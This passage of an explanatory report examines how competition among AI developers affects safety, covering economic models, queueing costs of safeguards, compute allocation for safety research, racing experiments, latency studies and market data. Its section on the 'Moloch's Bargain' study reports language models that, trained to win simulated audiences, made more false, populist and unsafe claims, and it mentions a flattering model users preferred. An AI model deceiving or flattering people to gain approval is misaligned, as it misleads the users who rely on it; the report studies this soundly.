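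In this example, 600 users need answer A and 400 need answer B. If all three providers offered A, each would get a third of the users. One of them does better by offering B, which brings it all 400 users who need B and leaves the other two to share the remaining 600. A single provider would give the wrong answer to at least 40% of users, but with three providers every user can get the right answer from at least one.

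Now suppose that a better model lets the providers divide the users into two groups of 500:

| Users | Need A | Need B | What the three providers offer | Users nobody serves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, everyone together | 600 | 400 | A, A, B | 0 |
| Better model, first group | 200 | 300 | A, B, B | 0 |
| Better model, second group | 400 | 100 | A, A, A | 100 |

In the second group, each provider gets about 167 users by offering A. A provider that switched to B would get only 100, so none does. The lowest error rate for a single provider has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the share of users who can't get a right answer from any provider has risen from zero to 10%.

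With equally popular providers and two possible answers, at least one provider serves the minority in a group if the minority's share of that group is greater than one divided by the number of providers. With six providers, the threshold is 17%, so one would offer B to the second group and every user would be served correctly again. Extra competitors help users here, whereas in most of the race models they add danger. Even with three providers, users do better than under a monopoly, which would be wrong for 30% of them. The finding is about what happens as models improve, not about whether competition serves users worse than monopoly.

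The example also assumes that users whom every provider fails still choose a provider. If they chose none, as in Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's model, offering A to the second group would bring each provider 133 users instead of 167. That is still more than 100, so the result would be the same.

Unequal reputations can produce the effect with only two providers. Suppose 30% of users choose the less popular provider when both are equally good. If a minority of 40% needs a different answer, Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of 18.75% for users. If a better model cuts that minority to 25%, both providers serve only the majority, and the error rate rises to 25%.

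They also tested the idea on 50,000 small photographs, with three to eight simulated providers building simple classifiers on top of existing image-recognition networks. In a ten-category task, users were better served when the providers used a network called ResNet18 than when they used VGG16, however many providers there were, even though a single provider would have made substantially more errors with ResNet18. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the neat numbers of the example, although the users and the market were simulated.

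The model matters for safety because customers can punish a developer for a fault only if some rival doesn't have it. If every developer finds it most profitable to make the same mistake, users who suffer from it can't avoid it by switching. Users of different developers' products may then be exposed to the same weakness, much as they would be if everyone used one company's AI.

The assumptions fit AI services badly. The providers all build on the same underlying AI model, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their own. The providers choose only their predictions, not their prices or what data to collect. They also have to commit to one answer, while a chatbot can give more than one or ask the user a question first. Finally, the economic model counts only errors that users experience, which leaves out harm to other people.

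### Reputation and the advantage of newcomers

A developer's reputation may also depend on whether its model is safe. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer. Each company's reputation suffers if its model breaks a safety standard, but the established company faces a stricter standard. The paper gives two reasons for this difference: some regulations place heavier duties on companies that train models with large amounts of computing power, and the public is more likely to discover faults in a model that answers many questions.

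Each company labels some of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest, and its model learns a blend of the two. When the two kinds of answer conflict, as they do when a user asks for dangerous information, making the model safer makes it less useful.

The established company can't remove this loss even with unlimited data, because the loss comes from what it teaches the model. Labelling half of its examples for safety causes a quarter of the shortfall in usefulness that labelling all of them would cause, and labelling 30% causes 9% of that full shortfall.

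A newcomer with no safety standard to meet labels everything for usefulness. Its only handicap is a shortage of data, which shrinks as it collects more. It catches up once that handicap is no larger than the established company's loss from safety, so it can catch up with a company that has unlimited data. If *q* is the share of examples that the established company labels for safety, the data the newcomer needs is proportional to

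$$q^{-2/\nu}$$

where *ν* sets how quickly errors fall with more data. With *ν* at 0.34, a value taken from work on language models, a newcomer needs about 20 times as much data to match a company that labels 30% for safety as one that labels 50%. The more an established company has to do for safety, the easier it is to catch.

If the newcomer must also meet a standard, it needs more data as the two standards get closer. Halving the gap multiplies the amount of data needed by about eight at first, and by about fifteen when the gap is smaller.

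Competition can therefore make AI services less safe even if no company lowers its own standard, because customers move to companies with weaker standards. Requiring newcomers to meet the same standard as established companies would prevent this but also make it harder for them to enter the market. Established companies might support such a rule for that reason, and Vipra and Korinek include strategic lobbying among the ways such companies could keep rivals out.

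Newcomers' advantage is probably smaller in practice. The companies in this model need only data, but Vipra and Korinek point out that developers also have to pay for computing power and talent. A newcomer that can manage with less data still needs chips. Some safety measures also reduce usefulness less than the model implies. A separate filter, for example, wrongly blocks some requests but doesn't change the answers to the rest.

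The bigger limitation for judging competitive pressure is that the model takes the established company's standard as given. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate when the established company loses its lead to a less careful one, but they don't model whether it would become less careful in response.

### Why fast service needs idle chips

Customers also leave when a service is slow. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates the wait to how busy the service is. In the simplest case, requests arrive at random and one server handles them in order, with processing times that vary at random around an average. The mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

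$$T = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{load}}$$

Capacity is the number of requests that the server can handle per second, and load is the number that arrive per second. For a capacity of 100 requests a second, the formula gives:

| Load (requests a second) | Idle capacity | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 0.05 seconds |
| 95 | 5% | 0.2 seconds |
| 99 | 1% | 1 second |

Processing a request takes only 0.01 seconds on average, and the rest of the response time is spent waiting in the queue. Requests come in bursts, and the server needs spare capacity to clear the backlog after each one. With only 1% to spare, it recovers so slowly that the next burst usually arrives before the backlog is cleared. Raising the load from 80% to 99% of capacity lets the same equipment handle 24% more requests, but customers wait 20 times as long on average for a response.

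The delay that a safeguard adds therefore depends on how busy the system is. A filter that needs 5% as much computation as the main model reduces the capacity of the same chips from 100 requests a second to about 95.2. At 80 requests a second, the filter raises the mean response time from 0.05 to 0.066 seconds, which nobody would notice. At 95, the time rises from 0.2 seconds to more than four. At 99, requests arrive faster than the system can process them with the filter running, and the developer has to turn some users away.

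A developer therefore has much more to gain from removing a filter when it is short of chips than when it has plenty. A developer that is short could also avoid the delay by buying 5% more chips, if it can get them in time. The pressure to weaken safeguards is probably greatest when demand has just jumped and the new chips haven't arrived.

The single-server formula is a simplification. A large AI service runs on many chips that each process several requests together, so a request tends to start sooner and take longer to finish than the formula implies. Requests also range from a one-line question to hours of programming, and this variation makes waits longer. Demand rises and falls with the working day, and developers often limit usage during surges instead of letting a queue build up. The figures in the table are therefore not forecasts for any real service, but waiting times rise sharply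 near full capacity in almost all queues.

A developer can sometimes use the chips it keeps spare for customers to run work that it can interrupt, such as large jobs for customers who accept a delay, or some research experiments. Safety research can use this spare capacity, but it then has to stop whenever the service gets busy.

### Competing on price and delay

In *Duopoly Pricing and Waiting Lines* (1978), the economists David Levhari and Israel Luski modelled two firms that sell the same service to customers who have to queue. Customers add the cost of their waiting time to the price and choose the firm with the lower total.

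One AI service might cost $20 a month and keep a user waiting for an hour in total, while another costs $30 and keeps the user waiting for half an hour. Someone who values an hour at $10 is better off with the first, at a total of $30 against $35, including the wait. Someone who values an hour at $50 is better off with the second, at $55 against $70. Two firms with identical equipment can end up charging different prices in a market like this. The more expensive firm is faster because it attracts fewer customers.

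Gad Allon and Awi Federgruen (2007), in *Competition in Service Industries*, let firms choose a waiting time as well as a price. Each firm promises its customers a certain mean waiting time and buys enough capacity to keep the promise. By the queueing formula, it needs

$$\text{capacity} = \text{load} + \frac{1}{T}$$

A firm needs spare capacity of 20 requests a second to achieve a mean response time of 0.05 seconds, whatever its load. This is 20% of total capacity for a firm with a load of 80 requests a second, but 2% for a firm with a load of 980. A large developer can therefore offer the same speed as a small one while leaving a much smaller share of its chips idle. This adds to the advantage of size that Vipra and Korinek attribute to the high fixed cost of training.

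How much spare capacity a firm buys depends on what it would lose by being slower. In a simple version of the model, each extra second of delay drives away a fixed number of requests. The most profitable amount of spare capacity is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{profit per request} \times \text{requests lost per second of delay}}{\text{cost of capacity}}}$$

where the profit is what remains after paying for the capacity that handles the request. If good alternatives make customers four times as ready to leave over a delay, a firm that kept 20 requests a second of spare capacity will want 40, which halves the mean time to 0.025 seconds. But if a price war cuts the profit on each request to a quarter, the firm will want only 10. Competition can therefore pull chips towards faster service or away from it, depending on whether rivals compete mainly on speed or on price.

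Neither model includes safety work. In both, firms use their equipment only to serve customers, and Allon and Federgruen's firms can buy as much capacity as they like at a fixed price. AI developers can't add chips at short notice, so over a few months any extra capacity for customers has to come from research or safety work. AI customers also care about quality as much as speed, and many will wait several minutes for a better answer. Developers therefore sell slow reasoning models alongside fast, cheaper ones, a choice that a waiting-time model can't represent.

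### Who gives up computing power for safety

Gan models how to divide computing power, starting from 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A regulator in the model wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe during the 18-month takeoff period by moving more computing power to safety, and must decide whether to take it from customers or capability research.

The regulator works within two limits. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The service budget caps how much service customers may lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5% of the service they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

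Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so customers lose proportionately less value than computing power. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces their computing power by 22% but the value by only 11.5%, which uses up the budget. Safety's share can then rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

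The regulator does better by spending the same budget early, when most of the danger that safety knowledge can reduce still lies ahead. Customers also lose less then, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. In the best schedule Gan found in which customers bear the loss, more than a third of computing power goes to safety at first. The share then falls in steps and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. This reduces the risk from 75% at full speed to 51%, without delaying any new model. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

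Taking the computing power from capability research also improves safety because slower progress leaves more time for learning, as in Gan's race model. At the allocation that gives safety 14.8% of computing power, each extra percentage point for safety reduces the hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and its chips become available. If customers can use those chips immediately, their share jumps to 95% and the value of their service rises by 64%, so they lose a lot from a delay. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the value rises by only 13% and customers lose little from a delay. The table shows how much hazard each source removes per unit of service that customers lose, at the same allocation. The units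 are arbitrary, so only the comparison between sources is meaningful.

| Source of the extra safety computing power | Freed chips can serve customers | Freed chips can't serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

So customers are the better source in the first case, and capability research is better in the second. The two are equally good when customers would have 63.5% of computing power after the takeoff period.

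The choice also depends on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers. Customers lose little when the first chips are taken, but they lose more with each further chip. Once the service budget passes about 30%, taking more chips for safety from capability research harms customers less than taking them directly from customers, even if all the research chips can later serve customers. With a budget of 69%, the best schedule that takes chips only from customers leaves a risk of 30%, compared with 21% for one that also cuts capability research.

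Other changes reverse the answer at the original budget. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power instead of 50%, it is always the better source to take from, because each percentage point taken causes less delay. Gan notes that Anthropic's accounts suggest its research share may be above 64%, though the figures combine research with free users and the company's own use.

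These results also depend on the assumption that the value of service rises with the square root of computing power. If it rises with the fourth root instead, so that the value added by each extra chip falls faster, capability research should contribute in both cases. If it rises with the power 0.75, customers should pay in both. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for AI tokens that point towards the fourth root, but treats the choice of exponent as an assumption.

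The fall from 75% to 51% depends on the same illustrative scenario as Gan's race model. It also depends on the regulator being able to tell safety research from capability research, and on safety research being very productive. Gan sets that productivity to match a judgment that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%.

The square root also doesn't capture how losing chips affects a busy service. If a service that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80 loses 22% of its chips, it can handle only 78. Customers would then face growing queues or tighter limits, and some would get no answer. An average loss of 11.5% could therefore be much worse for people who need the service at a busy hour. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so customers would regain the lost chips in about two months, but demand would probably have grown too.

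The model has only one developer, and its customers can't leave. The 12-month deadline stands in for a rival that might overtake it. Real customers who lost 11.5% of their service could switch to a competitor that hadn't cut its service, so a developer that made this cut for safety on its own might lose far more than 11.5% of its business. If a regulator made every developer do the same, customers would gain nothing by switching, but developers would still lose some sales because some people would use AI less.

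## Experiments on behaviour under competition

The race models assume that people take more risks when they have a rival, and the models of competition for customers assume that people leave a slow service. Researchers have tested how people behave in both situations. They have also trained language models to compete for an audience and measured what else changed.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of stopping after each one, so the expected length is nine rounds. Players also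 earn points in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who has gone furthest at the end wins another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share them. Only winners risk a "setback", in which they lose everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who played Unsafe a third of the time has a 20% risk of a setback.

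These rules give each player a reason to choose Unsafe at least once. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If only one of them chooses Unsafe, and does so once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points and, even in the 90% version, has only a 10% chance of losing them. But both players have this incentive. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect 61.2 points in the 10% version, slightly more than if both had played Safe, but only 6.8 in the 90% version.

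Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their hypotheses, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version.

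The researchers ran the 10% version after the first results had differed from their predictions. Unsafe play was more common in it, at 64%. However, the three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version but 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

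Surprisingly, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. Perhaps the wish to win outweighed the danger, or perhaps people had only a rough sense of the danger, although they had all passed a test on the rules. Their choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so (a coefficient of 0.607 in a logistic regression). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance of playing Unsafe would become about 65%.

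The same pattern means that players tend to choose Safe after a rival does. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms observe and respond to each other, better than Armstrong's, in which teams choose only once.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first-round move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

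All these patterns are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. Anyone who tests enough combinations of variables will find some that look significant by chance, so these patterns are best treated as hypotheses for the next experiment. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical model. In the pre-registered model, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs that played Unsafe throughout, rather than from players copying their rival's last move.

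The rival's moves were also not assigned at random, so a rival's Unsafe move may be a response to something the player did two rounds earlier. An experimenter could avoid this problem by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about competition is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk but not the competition. People might have played Unsafe often even without a rival, since it earned them more points in each round. Measuring the effect of rivalry would require giving some participants a rival and others none, while keeping the rewards otherwise the same.

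Players in this game also endanger only themselves when they take risks. In Gan's race model, much of the excess speed comes from developers ignoring the harm they might do to others, which the experiment leaves out. If a setback hurt everyone, players who care about other people might be more careful, but selfish players would have less reason to hold back because others would bear part of the harm.

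Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. When points strongly affect which strategies spread, players who start Unsafe and then copy their rival do best at 60% risk, and players who start Safe and then copy do best at 90%. The volunteers' choices showed no such difference. The model fits their choices best when points have only a weak influence and players often switch strategy at random. The model may explain the results, but its fit isn't independent evidence because the researchers designed it after seeing how people behaved.

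### Training models to win an audience

A developer may also unintentionally make its product less safe by training it to be popular. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

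The table gives the results for text feedback on items the models had not seen in training. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
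| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. They tested two models with two training methods on five measures, and harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the other two, Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

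The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect sound larger than it is. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three or four more pitches in a thousand. The untrained model's score varied by more than that across three checks of its messages by GPT-4o. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods, such as Llama's gain in votes and Qwen's rise in disinformation. The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because the share with false content nearly tripled and the three checks agreed closely.

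El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. With text feedback, the models gained more popularity on average in all three tasks than they had with the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales and populism rose again, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These results suggest that popularity doesn't always come at the expense of honesty, and that what a model learns depends on what its audience likes.

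El and Zou asked human participants to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after training. The participants also preferred the trained version, in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But they judged only the pitch, whereas a customer who buys a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users could reduce the problem by punishing made-up claims in this way.

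The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, so it measures the effect of training for an audience's approval. A monopolist might train its model the same way to get people to use it more. To isolate the effect of competition, the experiment would also have needed a model trained for approval without having to beat another message. Still, competition gives developers a strong reason to train on what users prefer. OpenAI had a related problem when users in live tests liked a flattering model.

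El and Zou came across one safeguard by accident when OpenAI's service rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material. They found no similar block on training for sales or social media.

### Strategy games

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers first developed in 2018, two teams play governments and two play technology companies racing to build very powerful AI. In each turn, a team decides how to spend its research capacity and takes up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty or spying on a competitor. Teams can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and near the end usually rolls dice to determine whether the most advanced AI is safe.

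Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe patterns that recurred across 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies generally raced. They told governments that safety was important, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and then secretly broke the agreement. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, for instance by taking over a company or partnering with it.

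When research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance the technology. This seems to conflict with Gan's result that developers would slow down if they published every capability finding immediately. In the game, though, companies also compete for researchers, and a company that can use more research capacity can still get ahead.

These games are weaker evidence than an experiment. No group played a version without rivals. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so a race is partly a product of the rules. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

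Some players may also have made their companies neglect safety because they had read that real companies would. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI races.

The games are more useful for finding possibilities that formal models leave out. For example, most race models don't include espionage, but teams in the game regularly stole each other's research. Such a theft could erase the lead that would have let a careful developer slow down.

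### Slowing a service on purpose

Internet companies have long tested the commercial value of speed by slowing their own services. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, describes experiments in which Google delayed search results for one group of users and compared them with a control group. Delays of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%. Users who had experienced the 0.4-second delay still made 0.21% fewer searches in the five weeks after it ended, according to *Google Speed Experiment Reference*, a blog post that quotes Google's announcement.

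Microsoft tested a longer delay on its search engine, Bing. *The Cost of Latency*, a blog post relaying figures from a 2009 conference, reports that a two-second slowdown reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. Delays may affect chatbot use differently, because people expect a search page to load at once but are used to watching a chatbot write.

Recent experiments with chatbots give mixed results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of an answer. The 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful than both other groups did, and as less useful than the 9-second group did. The delay didn't change how participants used the chatbot, but they had tasks to complete and so couldn't give up as a customer could.

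*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found the opposite for virtual agents, simulated characters that people talk with. Participants rated slower agents as less competent and engaging, and were less willing to talk to them again. Most said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. A pause that looks like careful thought in a written answer may feel awkward in a conversation. The results on future use are stated intentions, however, which people don't always follow.

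Visitors to compar:IA, a French government website, put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by sometimes replaying a stored answer instead of generating a new one, choosing between them at random. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this as an experiment. A replayed answer typically took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one.

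When visitors compared an instantly replayed answer with a new one and chose a winner, the replayed answer won only 22% of the time. The stored answers weren't bad, since the same text won 57% of such votes when visitors had watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the text superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared at once. People may give credit for work they can see, or they may find text easier to follow as it appears. Showing the answer instantly had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question.

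Chen and colleagues had no random assignment of waiting times, so they used congestion. When a model's provider was busy, answers of the same length took longer, for reasons unrelated to the visitor. Slower answers won about as many votes as faster ones. But across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait reduced the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. An estimate that used only the variation from congestion was similar, though much less precise. Almost all the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were one to two minutes. Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a website that gave free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect the conversations, and found that congestion made people less likely to continue there too.

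At the average rate that Chen and colleagues found, a safety filter that adds half a second to a 20-second answer would reduce the share of users who ask a second question by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect would probably be too small to measure, since moderate delays did little harm. On an overloaded service, the same filter could add far more than half a second and drive away more users.

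None of these experiments measured how many people left for a competitor. Chen and colleagues checked whether visitors came back to the site on another day within a week, and found that slow answers had no clear effect.

### From volunteers to companies

The delay results generalise best, because many participants were real users doing what they would have done anyway. However, the results apply mainly to people sitting at a screen. A business whose software calls a model 200 times in a row may care much more about the total time than about whether the text appears gradually.

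The race between volunteers is much less like a company's decisions. Its players competed for a prize of £2, and the session took about 20 minutes. A company has more to lose, and its lawyers, safety staff and investors may disagree about what to do. They could restrain a reckless manager or push a cautious one to keep up.

The volunteers also had far better information than AI developers do. The screen showed them which option was unsafe, its exact risk and the rival's last choice. A manager who cuts a week from a testing schedule doesn't know exactly how much risk that adds. The manager can see a competitor's new model, but usually not how much testing it had. Developers might copy each other less than the volunteers did because they can't see each other's shortcuts, or more because they assume their rivals are taking them.

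El and Zou trained models with about eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems have, and did nothing during training to discourage deception. Commercial developers can penalise false claims and test for side effects before release, but they also have much more feedback from users, so any fault that users like will have more opportunity to grow. The experiment gives developers good reason to check for this problem, but its percentages don't predict how common it will be in their products.

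Researchers could test people closer to the real decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran four of their games with groups from AI companies. Similar groups could play the volunteers' race, with some randomly assigned to face a rival and others to develop the technology alone.

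## Market data on competition over performance

Published test scores, prices and usage figures record what AI developers released and what customers then chose, so they come closer than experiments to showing what customers reward.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. These were the longest leads:

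| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The leading model can change without the leading developer changing. OpenAI replaced o1-mini with o1, so it had the top model for 194 days in a row, about four times the median lead. A customer who always wanted the best model could have stayed with OpenAI throughout that time. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading developer since GPT-4's release, though its count ends later than Epoch's own.

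Epoch treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5's lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. The uncertainty range for each score runs from about 147 to 157, so the two models may be equally capable. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer.

Counting how many developers have held first place can also miss competition. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that four developers launched new models between 8 and 16 July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place on Artificial Analysis's index, but its lead shrank from four points to one. The number of developers with a model scoring above 50 rose from two in early June to six.

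The timing suggests that rivalry may cause this pace. While GPT-4 had no equal, OpenAI went almost a year without releasing anything that scored higher. Once rivals had caught up, OpenAI replaced its leading models after 96, 58 and 61 days. However, the technology and the money available also changed over the same years. OpenAI's o1 introduced models that reason at length before answering, which raised scores sharply, and other developers could build on the idea. A monopolist with the same discovery and chips might also have released better models more often than OpenAI did in 2023.

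Short leads make delay look expensive. If rivals' release dates are fixed, a developer that spends three extra weeks testing a model loses almost half of a seven-week lead. The cost in sales depends on how many customers switch when the leader changes.

### Counting releases

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese AI companies in September 2026, according to UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a Taiwanese news report. The count includes image and speech models but excludes those built on another company's model. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, put the September total for five large US developers at 10 to 12 or more, but its rough count includes updates and variants. The two figures therefore don't show which country's developers released more.

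The testing website BenchLM, whose figures UDN also reported, counted two language models released by eight Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. It counted 59 from US companies over the same nine months, or between six and seven a month. Chinese companies released more than US companies in several individual months.

BenchLM's first Chinese figure, two releases, looks too low. Epoch's data include at least four releases by Chinese developers between January and March: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 3.5 Flash. BenchLM may have used a narrower definition or missed some models, so the apparent jump from two to 17 is weak evidence that Chinese development sped up. The rise from 17 to 20 is small.

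All these counts depend on the definition of a release. If a developer trains one large model and sells it in three sizes, that could count as one release or three. UDN reports that Chinese companies are concentrating on small, cheap models, partly because AI agents use so many tokens when they call a model repeatedly to carry out long tasks. A smaller version of a model that has already been tested may need less new testing than a more capable model.

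Release counts don't show whether safety suffered. A company that doubles its releases might halve the testing for each, or it might hire more testers and test each model as much as before. Distinguishing these cases requires data on how long each model was tested and what the testers found.

### How far behind the free models are

Developers also compete with open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates trail closed models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was eight points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

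This method favours open-weight models when scores are close. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

Kimi K2.6, which China's Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the stricter rule. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 Pro from October 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By that rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, and the lag grew each day until a better open-weight model appeared.

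Open-weight models may trail closed ones by more than six months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at about seven months on a test of furniture assembly instructions and six to seven months on cyber abilities.

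The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long a developer can charge a high price for an ability nobody else offers. It also limits how much one developer can achieve by being cautious. If a closed developer blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, an open-weight model may offer similar help about half a year later, and whoever runs it can remove its safeguards. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

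### The best, the cheapest or the familiar

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied which models customers choose. They collected usage and price data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They compared these data with company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and measured each model's capability using test scores from Artificial Analysis.

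The sales leaders also changed quickly. The most-used model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in late 2025 had accounted for just 20% of usage four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

Yet at least 90% of usage went to models that scored well below the best available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted role-play or translation mostly used much weaker ones. For many tasks, a better model apparently wasn't worth the higher price.

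Customers often chose more expensive models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but their share of tokens stayed below 30% throughout 2025. Customers may have valued reliability, familiarity or abilities that the tests missed. They also used falling prices to buy better models. The token-weighted median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a later version of the study quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

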